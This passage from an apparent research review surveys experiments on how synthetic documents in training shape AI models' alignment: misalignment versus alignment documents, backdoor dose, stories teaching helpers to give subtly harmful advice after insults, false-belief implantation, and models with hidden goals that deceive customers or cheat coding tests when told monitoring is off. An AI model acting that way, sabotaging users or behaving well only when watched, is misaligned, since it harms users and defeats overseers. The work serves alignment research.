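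For each of 2,671 questions drawn from articles, the researchers had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation picks one of the two options, and about 2,800 in which it picks the other. Every document explains why the AI avoided the option it didn't pick. The formats included research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each set came to about 7.5 million documents and 5.5 billion tokens. The other 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond situations the model has read about.

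The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

The alignment documents had a very large effect, which was just as strong on the held-out questions. Removing the natural writing about AI also lowered the rate, by 14 and 18 percentage points, so ordinary web text about AI seems to make a base model's choices somewhat worse.

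Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because each complete run cost about $35,000. Their error bars cover variation between eight versions of the prompt, not variation between training runs. A difference of 36 points is very unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the six-point rise from the misalignment documents could be.

The test is also simple, since the models choose between two written options and never have to carry out the action. Good character also involves more than choosing well in dilemmas about AI safety. The models hardly differed on a questionnaire about the five standard dimensions of personality, such as openness and agreeableness. The alignment documents did lower the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences.

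### Why the two sets had such unequal effects

The two sets of documents were almost the same size, but the alignment documents lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points, from 45% to 9%, while the misalignment documents raised it by 6 points, to 51%. Neither of the dose rules for traits predicts this difference. Under the frequency rule, the fall to 9% would mean that the synthetic documents outweigh the relevant ordinary text by four to one, so the same weight of misalignment documents should have raised the rate to (0.45 + 4)/5, or 89%. Under the evidence rule, the alignment documents divided the odds of a misaligned choice by about eight, so the misalignment documents should have multiplied the odds by about eight, raising the rate to 87%.

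The test may be part of the explanation. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that ignores their content scores 50%, which makes the model trained on misalignment documents hard to distinguish from one with no preference. But the same kind of document, given only at the end of training, raised the rate to 67% or more, so the test can detect a preference for misaligned actions.

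In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the misalignment model became much less misaligned, even though it was still training on misalignment documents at the same rate as before. The researchers can't explain this and found no obvious mistake in their set-up. Midtraining also added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test's format, so the scores from before and after midtraining began may not measure quite the same thing.

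### Removing the competition

Tice and colleagues also added the alignment documents to the filtered text. This is close to a direct test of the effect of the documents' share of the writing about AI, because their number and their share of the whole corpus stayed the same. The 5 billion tokens of synthetic text made up about 10% of the writing about AI in the unfiltered corpus, which also contained 46.5 billion tokens of flagged text, and nearly all of it in the filtered corpus.

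This roughly tenfold increase made little difference. The rate of misaligned choices was 9.2% with the competing text and 4.2% without it, or 5.9% and 4.0% on the held-out questions. Some of that gap must come from the filtering, which had lowered the rate even without synthetic documents. After post-training, the filtered model made misaligned choices slightly more often than the unfiltered one without a system prompt, at 15.6% against 13.2%.

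If the relevant context were everything written about AI, the frequency rule would have predicted a much larger difference. The rule could still hold for a narrower context. Very little web text describes an AI system choosing between its developers' wishes and its own survival, so the synthetic documents may have dominated that subject in both corpora. Šekrst's low counts of reported machine speech fit this explanation. This would help developers, because the amount of text needed to dominate a rarely discussed subject doesn't depend on the billions of tokens about AI in general.

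The subject also seems to matter more than the number of tokens. In an experiment with filtered data, the researchers replaced the documents in midtraining with fiction. One set had 5,219 rewritten classics (881 million tokens), such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Another had 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both had a much smaller effect than the 500 million tokens of matched documents. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or because the matched documents resemble the test. The special-token stories helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was that character, as one would expect of a description tied to a unique name.

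### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. About 150,000 of the conversations dealt with safety, but these were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic content rather than AI systems deceiving people or seeking power.

Without a system prompt, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with alignment documents 13%. With a system prompt instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34%, 28% and 9%. The effect of the alignment documents shrank from 36 points to between 22 and 24, but persisted much better than most of the effects in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The documents and the post-training differ too much between the two studies to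 say why.

However, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues point to earlier research in which models trained on toxic text were easier to train away from toxicity. OLMo 3, a separate open model with 7 billion parameters from which they took most of their post-training, scored 15% without a system prompt. Its pretraining and the rest of its training were much stronger, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that alignment documents are not the only way to reach a rate of about 15%.

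### Timing against share

In the runs described so far, the synthetic documents appeared throughout base-model training. The researchers also tried spreading a smaller set over midtraining alone, or putting it in an extra final stage with repeated midtraining text. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The rates after post-training were measured without a system prompt.

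| Documents | Synthetic tokens | Share of that stage | Alignment set, base model | Alignment set, after post-training | Misalignment set, base model | Misalignment set, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
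| Final billion tokens | 500 million | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, eleven times as much text had slightly less effect than the smaller amount. The comparison is quite strict, because the model trained on documents throughout received the same synthetic mix in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, on top of 5 billion tokens in pretraining. With the alignment set, both models were close to zero, so the extra documents had little room to show an effect. With the misalignment set there was plenty of room, and the model trained on more text ended 16 points lower.

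This is evidence against any simple rule that more documents always have a larger effect. It also doesn't support a rule based on share of the whole corpus, since the late documents made up only 0.09% of all base-model training but had a larger effect than documents at 1%. Share of the current training stage fits the results better, because raising it from 1% to 50% with the number of documents fixed strengthened both effects. But this fiftyfold increase added only five or six points, and other things changed with it.

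The most obvious problem is recency, because the dense documents were the last thing the base model was trained on before the test. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes an experiment with documents about compassion, warns that its own results may be amplified because the model learned that text last. It adds that mixing such text in from the beginning might work even better, so the late placement could bias the results in either direction.

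The learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining. For the extra stage, the researchers raised it back to its midtraining peak, then let it fall to zero over one billion tokens. At about 4.2 million tokens per update, midtraining took roughly 12,000 updates, each with some 42,000 synthetic tokens, while the final stage took only about 240, each with around 2.1 million. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, concentrating the poisoned examples in fewer updates made each example less effective. Here the more concentrated schedule had the greater effect, perhaps because recency and the reset learning rate outweighed any loss from concentration.

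A fairer test would place the same dense block of documents at the beginning of midtraining in one run and at the end in another, so that only its position differed. Tice and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

Measurements during midtraining suggest that 500 million tokens was more than enough. The researchers tested the models every 2,000 steps and found that most reached their final rate fairly early in the stage. By the first test, a model had read about 84 million synthetic tokens in midtraining, or about 114,000 documents if their average length matched that of the whole set. A smaller dose might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include a run with one.

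Post-training changed the ranking of the alignment models. The final-stage model rose from 0.9% to 15.2% and lost its lead over the model trained on the documents throughout, while the midtraining model fell well behind both. With the misalignment set, the late models stayed well above the baseline, but the early one dropped below it. A ranking of schedules made before post-training can therefore differ from the ranking for the finished assistant.

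### The same reflections from the start

Minder and colleagues trained two models on the same number of reflections. The early model, which saw them throughout pretraining, did better on values than the late model, which saw the same ones only in midtraining. Tice and colleagues also found that, after post-training, the model trained on their alignment documents throughout did better than the midtraining one. The results from Tice and colleagues' base models may seem to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding, but Minder and colleagues tested only after post-training.

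The reflections came from a language model with a written constitution of 35 articles. It read a web page up to a random point, then commented on the content in the first person and cited any article that applied. The researchers did this for every page that a classifier marked as harmful, and for a random sample of harmless pages with the same number of tokens. In all, 51.4 million of about 500 million pages received a reflection. A special token marked the beginning of each reflection, and the model being trained could not use the reflection when processing the rest of the page, so it processed the page as if nothing had been inserted.

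One of the tests, AI Risk, presents moral dilemmas in which at least one of the two options is a risky action such as deception. In one example, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug contains fabricated results. The AI can report the fabrication or hide it to keep the drug available to patients. The researchers checked the labels in the original set of dilemmas and used only the dilemmas whose labels were clearly correct, which were fewer than half. The ranking of the models was the same with the original labels.

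The experiment used two scales. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky option about 4 percentage points less often than the late one. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. Almost all of that gap came from the early model, which chose the risky option 18 points less often than a model trained without reflections, while the late model did no better than that model. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice first among its values, while the late model and those without reflections favoured learning and creativity.

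At the larger scale, both models trained on the same 2.7 billion tokens of reflections, so neither the count nor the share of reflections can explain the 19-point gap. The late model's reflections all came in the last tenth of training, where they were roughly ten times as dense. They had a smaller effect on values despite being more concentrated and more recent.

The wider gap in the larger models is harder to interpret. The smaller models were trained on about 10 million reflections and the larger ones on 51.4 million, but these made up almost the same share of the pretraining data. The number of reflections might therefore explain the larger effect, but their share would not. The larger models also had more parameters and far more ordinary text to learn from, and any of these differences could have widened the gap.

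A model trained on every reflection twice, once in pretraining and again in midtraining, scored about the same on values as the early model but was more resistant to jailbreaks.

### Reflections are not descriptions

These results may not carry over to descriptive documents. A reflection carries out a judgement in the voice that the assistant will later use, so it is closer to a demonstration than to a description of an AI system that judges fairly. In smaller runs, Minder and colleagues rewrote the reflections in the third person. The resulting model followed the constitution hardly better than one trained without reflections, although it resisted jailbreaks slightly better. The placement and number of the reflections had not changed, so the grammatical person accounted for much of the improvement.

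Post-training made the other large difference. The researchers used 300,000 conversations whose answers they had rewritten in the voice of the reflections. When they used the original answers to the same prompts, the early model lost its special advantage on AI Risk. Replacing the token that had marked the reflections in pretraining with a standard label for the assistant's turn had little effect. The model seems to have linked the assistant to the reflections through the character's voice and values rather than through a label.

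A further experiment shows the connection more directly. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which that article applied. The early model, which had now read the article only in pretraining, still cited it 21% as often as it did after complete post-training. A model without reflections never cited it, since it had no way of knowing that the article existed.

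In Tice and colleagues' post-training, by contrast, the safety examples covered different risks from the documents. They suspect that this mismatch explains why some of their alignment models got worse during post-training. If so, the effect of a given number of documents depends partly on whether the later dialogues match them.

The values from pretraining were not permanent in Minder and colleagues' models either. When the researchers trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them did worse on values, though the early ones still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented the decline.

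### A larger model with reasoning training

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues reported much weaker results from the most realistic test so far. They trained a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens), with no other text in this stage. One run used alignment documents, another used misalignment documents, and a third skipped the stage.

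All three models then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

As expected, the model trained on the alignment documents scored best on Tice and colleagues' own questions, and the model trained on the misalignment documents scored worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models scored much higher than Tice and colleagues' models, which left less room for improvement.

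Outside those questions, the content of the documents hardly mattered. The researchers used seven tests of chat behaviour, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deception. The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five. The model trained on the alignment documents did better in a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on the misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The three models did not differ significantly on average in tests where they acted as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

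Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on both kinds of test, even though it rewarded only correct answers, not good conduct. As this training went on, the models behaved better on every chat test except blackmail.

Both models trained on the documents scored at least as well as the model without them on every chat test. The researchers suggest that any documents on the subject, good or bad, make alignment a more prominent idea for the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily from reinforcement learning. A control run on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have made this explanation more convincing, since the extra training might have helped by itself.

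If the suggestion is right, it also explains some of the asymmetry in Tice and colleagues' results. Alignment documents would improve the model both through what they claim and by raising the subject, while in misalignment documents these two effects would oppose each other. This fits the odd finding that the model with misalignment documents throughout pretraining was better than the baseline after post-training, but it doesn't fit the late misalignment models, which stayed worse.

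The experiment mainly suggests that using a large number of documents doesn't guarantee a large effect. The researchers trained the model on over 900 times as many documents as it takes to install a backdoor, and these made up the entire training stage, but the model's behaviour as an agent barely changed. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the model's pretraining corpus, so the documents' share of all its training is unknown. The researchers mention that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that the effects of documents placed earlier in training might last better through reinforcement learning.

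They also used only one kind of document, fictional scenarios that ended in a good or a bad choice, and the later training was unrelated to the subject. Training aimed at conduct can have much broader effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training.

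Documents work better when later training deals with the same subject. Li and colleagues trained models on documents and then on examples of the intended behaviour, and the combination beat the examples alone whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000. According to Anthropic's account of the work, 41 million tokens of documents, about an eighth of the text in OpenAI's experiment, were enough to reduce misbehaviour in tests of agents. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI's weak results had less to do with the number of documents than with what they said and what training followed them.

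## Fine-tuning on a hundred to a few thousand documents

Tice and colleagues changed their models with millions of documents, and OpenAI's follow-up used 230,000. Researchers have changed the behaviour of finished chat models by fine-tuning them on far fewer. In *Story Imprinting*, the smallest effective set was 100 short stories, fewer than the 250 documents that install a backdoor in pretraining. But these stories are about people rather than AI systems, and the behaviour appears only after an insult, so it is more like a backdoor than a change in general character.

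### A hundred stories about insulted helpers

The study tested whether a chat model picks up habits from people in fiction. A language model wrote stories in which one person asks another for advice on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In the sabotage stories, the two are polite until the person asking for advice suddenly insults the helper. The helper stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the benign stories, both people remain polite and the advice is good throughout.

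They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for one pass on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were sabotage stories, with four random seeds for each mixture. In every training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one. The assistant writes about harmful advice but never gives any, so the stories describe the behaviour rather than demonstrate it. The distinction is not sharp, because each story contains a dialogue that looks a lot like a chat between a user and an assistant.

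For the test, another language model played a user who needed help with one of 12 problems, such as adjusting an insulin dose or a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. None of these problems appeared in the stories. In half of the conversations, the user insulted the assistant partway through.

After fine-tuning on data that included 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the total), GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on benign stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user, and the original GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3%. Severe cases, in which the assistant confidently made a dangerous choice sound sensible, occurred in 9.1% of conversations with a rude user after training on 100 sabotage stories and in 27.5% after training on 2,000.

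Kimi-K2.6, an open model, gave harmful advice to rude users in 18.6% of conversations after fine-tuning on 100 sabotage stories and in 59.9% after 2,000. This result is harder to interpret because the original Kimi already did so in 2.6% of cases, and a version trained only on benign stories did so in 5.0%. The researchers read some of these transcripts and found that the model took back its earlier safe advice after the insult, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of that advice. They regard this as a kind of sycophancy.

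The same thing could explain part of GPT-4.1's 16%, so the researchers ran a stricter test with fixed messages. The insult had nothing to do with the advice, and the user then asked the assistant to choose between two options but showed no preference for either. In one case, the user had mentioned an eight-month-old son and later asked whether to stir banana or honey into the baby's oatmeal (honey can give infants botulism).

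In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the unsafe option after training on 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000, it recommended it in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the scenario. Kimi recommended it in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases after 100 stories and in 12.8% to 53.1% after 2,000. In one of the four scenarios, however, even the version of Kimi trained on benign stories recommended it 12.6% of the time.

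Whether 100 stories are enough to affect GPT-4.1 depends on the test. They had a clear effect when an angry user kept pressing the assistant, but not when the user calmly offered a safe option and an unsafe one. Benign stories didn't produce the 16%, but it may be partly because the model gives in more easily after an insult.

### Twenty times the count and twenty times the share

Every data set had 6,000 stories, so going from 100 to 2,000 sabotage stories multiplied both their number and their share by 20. *Story Imprinting* presents its result as consistent with the finding that it takes a near-constant number of examples to install a backdoor, but the result is equally consistent with a rule based on share.

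The share within the context, however, did not change. The benign stories contain no insults, so every insulted helper in the training data gave harmful advice, whether there were 100 or 2,000 of them. Under the frequency rule, both models should behave the same way once they have finished learning. The rate still rose about threefold, which suggests that 100 stories were too few for that. The number of exposures would then be the limiting factor, as it was for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which failed with 100 poisoned documents. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-4.1 and Kimi had presumably seen many assistants stay helpful to rude users in their original training, and the stories had to compete with those examples.

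Kimi was trained on 16 stories per update, so one pass through 6,000 stories took 375 updates. If the stories came in random order, about 88 updates included at least one sabotage story when there were 100 of them, and nearly all 375 did when there were 2,000. A twentyfold increase in sabotage stories therefore produced only about a fourfold increase in updates that included the behaviour. The excess of harmful advice over the rate for benign stories also rose about fourfold, from 13.6 to 54.9 percentage points. Two dataset sizes are far too few to establish a curve, and the match could be a coincidence, but it fits Souly and colleagues' suspicion that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on the behaviour.

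Two more data sets would separate the effect of the number of sabotage stories from the effect of their share of the data. The table gives that share for four combinations, of which the main experiment covered only those in the 6,000-story column.

| Sabotage stories | Among 6,000 stories | Among 120,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.08% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 1.7% |

If the number of sabotage stories determines the effect, 2,000 of them among 120,000 documents should produce as much harmful advice as 2,000 among 6,000. If their share of the documents determines it, they should produce only as much as 100 among 6,000.

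The result would also depend on what the other 114,000 stories are about. If they were benign stories without insults, the behaviour would still appear in 100% of the stories with insults. Adding stories in which an insulted helper keeps giving good advice would lower that share drastically. A complete experiment would therefore need both kinds of added story, and ideally a third set of unrelated texts to isolate the effect of longer training.

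### Preferences that need no trigger

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* tests something closer to a trait, because the behaviour has no trigger. The researchers wrote 4,000 stories in which a helper gives competent advice, either on spreadsheets or to somebody going through a hard time. The helper never expresses a preference for either kind of task, but the narration hints at one, for example when the helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke as a spreadsheet question comes up. Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narrator named the preference.

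After training on stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time. The rate was 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories and 36% without this training. The preference spread to tasks that the stories never mentioned. Models trained on stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models trained on stories whose helpers seemed to dislike them. A version with Latin and botany gave similar results.

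The model only had to answer A or B, not carry out either task, so the test measures only its stated preferences. The experiment shows that 4,000 stories containing the preference are enough when they make up the whole data set. The researchers didn't vary the number of stories here, so we don't know from this experiment whether 400 would be enough.

The experiment also shows why a control with similar text is essential. In a repeat with GPT-4.1, the neutral stories alone considerably reduced the model's preference for spreadsheets. Without that control, the hints of dislike would have appeared to cause the entire drop.

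### Which characters have an effect

In the rival-pair experiments, the researchers held the number of stories constant and varied the types of character. Each data set had 8,000 stories, about 5.5 million tokens, divided equally between two types of character. When told not to do something, a character of one type starts talking about bees, and a character of the other type about crows. Half of each type's stories included this habit. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn.

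When one type of character was helpful and the other dismissive, Kimi-K2.6 took on the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smaller, about 30% against 20%, when the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the Assistant takes on more habits from characters who resemble it.

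The model had learned the other habits too. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal. In another data set, the rival character was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended each reply in French. The more of these features the system prompt gave the model, the more often it used that character's animal. Testing only the default Assistant would therefore have made the stories about rival characters look much less effective than they were.

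In the most controlled version, the researchers wrote stories in which the helper owns a university-branded mug or sweatshirt, and filled in the university's name last. They used either an elite university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. GPT-4.1 took on the habits of the helpers with elite-university items in 49.6% of conversations and those of the other helpers in 21.7%.

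The effect extended to moral views, again without a trigger. In a set of 6,000 stories, some characters argued for putting future generations first, and others for putting people alive today first. The university names again made a difference:

| Training stories | Open answers that put the future first | Choice of a future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 25.2% | 16.3% |
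| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters argue for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

In the open answers, the rate more than doubled between the two elite conditions. These had the same number of stories and by design differed only in which university went with which view, so neither the number nor the share of the arguments can explain the difference. On the choice of charity, however, simply fine-tuning on stories about moral philosophy had a larger effect than the university names did.

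The researchers suggest that models represent the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities, perhaps simply because it is knowledgeable. Models may instead defer to prestigious institutions. Slocum and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since the credibility of the people cited in their documents made little difference, but none of their documents supported a rival claim.

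In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. If that holds generally, the 9.3% of web text that Tice and colleagues flagged as being about AI would be only part of the relevant material, because a novel with a kind doctor or an interview with a patient engineer could also affect what the model learns about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* cites a similar finding by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced a reply in which an assistant didn't want to be shut down. One of the top results was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

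### The same kind of stories as plain documents

Most of these stories were formatted as an assistant's answers in a chat, which may have tied them to the Assistant more closely than web text would. To check, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the rival-pair stories as plain documents. A base model has no default Assistant, so they evoked one at test time with a few sample dialogues. This assistant favoured the habits of the helpful character in all five pairs. Different sample dialogues evoked an irritable character called Fred, who preferred the habits of the sarcastic and dismissive characters.

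The effect therefore doesn't require the chat format, at least when thousands of stories illustrate each habit. This experiment didn't test whether 100 sabotage stories would work as plain documents.

The evidence on dilution is mixed. Simple triggered behaviours persisted when the researchers combined the stories with UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary chat dialogues. In the base model, however, adding text like that used in pretraining substantially weakened the effect. The two tests differ in the behaviour, the format and the kind of added text, so it's hard to say which difference made the stories more vulnerable to dilution in the base model. The base-model result is more relevant to concerns about a few thousand stories on the web, and it gives less support to the idea that a fixed number of stories is enough regardless of how much other text is added.

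### Small sets of documents about AI

Most experiments with documents about AI systems have used larger sets than *Story Imprinting* did, but a few used sets nearly as small. The table lists some of these experiments in order of the number of documents. The token counts for the stories and for Jose and Stastny's documents are estimates from average lengths. A dash means the study's description of its corpus gives no share.

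| Study | Documents carrying the claim or behaviour | Share of the training documents | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Story Imprinting* | 100 stories about people (about 0.1 million tokens) | 1.7% | Harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user, against 0.9% after benign stories |
| Berglund and colleagues | 300 short descriptions of each chatbot | 9.5% | Between 0% and 100% in the largest model, depending on the chatbot's task |
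| Jose and Stastny, smallest set | About 1,500 (about 5 million tokens) | 1% | A higher misalignment score, almost entirely because of one blackmail test |
| Research note on Qwen3-32B | 20,000 for each false belief (about 20 million tokens) | 33% | Some of the harmless errors described, but few of the dangerous ones |
| Donnelly and colleagues | 164,470 (about 90 million tokens) | — | The section sign in 0.4% to 99.9% of answers, depending on the test, after further fine-tuning and with a prompt announcing an evaluation |

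The effect doesn't grow steadily with either the number of documents or their share of the training data. The studies also differ in their models, behaviours and tests, so the table can't support any rule. It does show that results can vary more within one study than between studies.

The largest set, 164,470 documents reinforced by training examples that contained the section sign, had almost no visible effect when the model acted as an agent. Donnelly and colleagues tested the model with a system prompt stating that it was an X100 and was being evaluated. According to the documents, it should then always have added the sign. It did so in 94.3% of its answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but in only 6.3% on AgentHarm and 0.4% on Agentic Misalignment, two tests in which models act as software agents.

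The further training also makes it hard to isolate what the documents did. After the document stage, the model already used the sign, but it reasoned at length about whether someone was testing it and whether it should use the sign. The researchers then trained it on edited answers without that reasoning, keeping only answers that used the sign on test prompts and answers that didn't on ordinary prompts. This second stage therefore gave the model direct examples of the behaviour the documents described.

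*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) used similar documents about type hints, which are notes in Python code on what kind of data a function expects. Each document was three to five paragraphs long and claimed that large language models write type hints only when AI researchers are evaluating them. Because the claim covers language models in general, a model can apply it to itself without first identifying with an invented name.

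Baek and colleagues report neither the number of documents nor their effect before any other training. They tested whether sycophancy makes models more sensitive to signs of a test. After fine-tuning on flattering answers, three of four models became significantly better at using type hints for prompts in a researcher's style and leaving them out for ordinary ones. Apparently, training on something else can change how clearly a model shows a behaviour described in earlier documents, without adding more of those documents.

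### When the disposition is already there

Documents about a model's situation, rather than its character, can also change its behaviour. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) used such documents to try to expose models that behave well only because they suspect that someone is watching. They gave two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, a hidden goal in the system prompt and told them to pursue it only when they were confident that nobody would notice. For a third, GPT-OSS-120B, they used a version that other researchers had already trained to seek reward.

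The researchers then added a notice that monitoring was switched off. The models often treated it as a possible trap and kept behaving well. So the researchers fine-tuned them on synthetic documents that made the notice credible, for instance by describing the technical fault behind it.

In a simple test, Kimi played a sales assistant whose customer asks about drawbacks before subscribing. With the notice present, Kimi hid the company's bad practices in 11% of cases before fine-tuning on the documents and 90% afterwards. Its behaviour hardly changed when the notice was absent. Across the main tests, fine-tuning widened the gap in misconduct between unmonitored and monitored conditions by 24 to 68 percentage points. In a test on falsified data, documents supporting one notice had little effect when the prompt contained a different one, so the effect depended on the particular claim.

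These are much larger changes than Hu and colleagues achieved with documents that called Claude a cheat. The likely reason is that the prompt or earlier training had already given the models a motive to misbehave, and the documents only removed a reason for caution. Creating a new disposition is harder, so the amount of text needed for one purpose is a poor guide to the amount needed for the other.

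### Accepting a claim and acting on it

Haroen and colleagues also recorded whether the models accepted the notice in their reasoning, so the models' beliefs can be compared with their actions. In one set of coding tasks, DeepSeek could pass all the tests only by cheating. Fine-tuning on the documents raised the share of answers in which it accepted the notice from 48% to 84%. Among those answers, the rate of cheating rose from 33% to 67%. DeepSeek never cheated in answers where it doubted the notice, before or after fine-tuning.

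Overall, cheating rose from 16% to 58%. If the documents had only made the model accept the notice more often, and it had still cheated in 33% of the answers where it did so, the total would have reached just 28%. More than half of the increase therefore came from a greater willingness to act on the notice once the model had accepted it. Perhaps it accepted the notice with more confidence than before. A general increase in the willingness to cheat is less likely, because DeepSeek never cheated in 100 attempts when told in the prompt that the monitor was active. Kimi's results were less clear, since its rate of cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32% in a different set of coding tasks.

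The best evidence on how many documents it takes to implant a claim comes from Slocum and colleagues' work on false facts about the world. Their threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents depends on how they measured belief. By 10,000 documents, models gave answers consistent with the more plausible falsehoods on open and multiple-choice questions. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, and on a harder test of belief, results kept improving with more documents.

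All of these tests measure what the model says. To test whether a model also uses an implanted claim, the researchers gave it a task in which the claim mattered but the prompt didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F had to write the software for a smart oven. Models trained on the full set of 40,000 documents usually applied the implanted claims, except for the most absurd ones. The variety of the documents affected how models did these tasks, and an experimenter who only asked direct questions would miss that effect.

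A model can act on a claim without endorsing it. One model, fine-tuned on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, used this false law to solve physics problems. But when asked what was wrong with a text containing the law, it could identify the law as false.

The number of documents required also depends on what the model already believes. Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability the model gave to each of 24 false claims before fine-tuning. This probability predicted much of the variation in how well fine-tuning instilled the claims (*r*² was nearly 0.6 on most tests), and it was a better predictor than the model's rating of each claim's plausibility. This fits the role of prior odds in the evidence rule. If the same holds for traits, a few thousand documents might be enough to make an assistant slightly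 more formal but not to convince it that it enjoys lying.

The training method also matters. The researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model, which is common practice. With the smallest possible adapter, one pass through 40,000 documents gave much weaker results than usual, while ten passes through the same documents gave strong ones. The number of documents needed for an effect therefore depends partly on the amount of training.

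### Belief without any documents about the claim

Fine-tuning can even get a model to act on a false claim that none of its training documents mention. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 200 to 500 documents for each of many false facts. Before each document, they stated the relevant fact inside a special tag. At test time, they put a new fact in the tag and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as a failure if it followed the fact but mentioned the prompt as its source.

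The original model succeeded in 9% of cases. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 facts, a hundred times as many, raised it only another 21 percentage points, to 86%. At 200 to 500 documents per fact, 100 facts correspond to 20,000 to 50,000 documents, and 10,000 facts to 2 to 5 million.

The new fact is in the prompt, so this is not out-of-context learning. The documents taught the model a general habit of accepting whatever appeared in the tag. The resulting beliefs were also weaker than ordinary implanted ones. When a user objected that authoritative sources contradicted a claim, the model gave it up more often than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

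Those single-fact models had also largely lost the ability to tell real things from fictional ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether various things were real, including well-known fictional examples such as Hogwarts and names they had made up. Models trained on many facts could still mostly tell the difference. Training on ten thousand documents supporting one false claim had affected the single-fact models' judgement on unrelated matters. An experiment on a model's character could run into the same problem, and comparing the model with one trained on equally many documents about a different subject would help to detect it.

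## When ordinary data weakens the effect and when it strengthens it

In experiments, ordinary data has sometimes removed a trait and sometimes made it much stronger, depending largely on how closely the data resembles the examples that carry the trait. A rule based on those examples' share of the training data does not account for this, because it treats all ordinary data as diluting the trait.

Suppose a set of documents says an assistant called Alba flatters its users. A recipe is unrelated to this claim, and a review that praises Alba's frank criticism is contrary to it. A review that praises the frank criticism of another assistant, Corin, is closely matched, because it has the same subject and format but lacks both the trait and Alba's name. The review of Corin would be contrary if it named Alba instead, or if the documents said that AI assistants in general flatter their users.

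### Unrelated web pages

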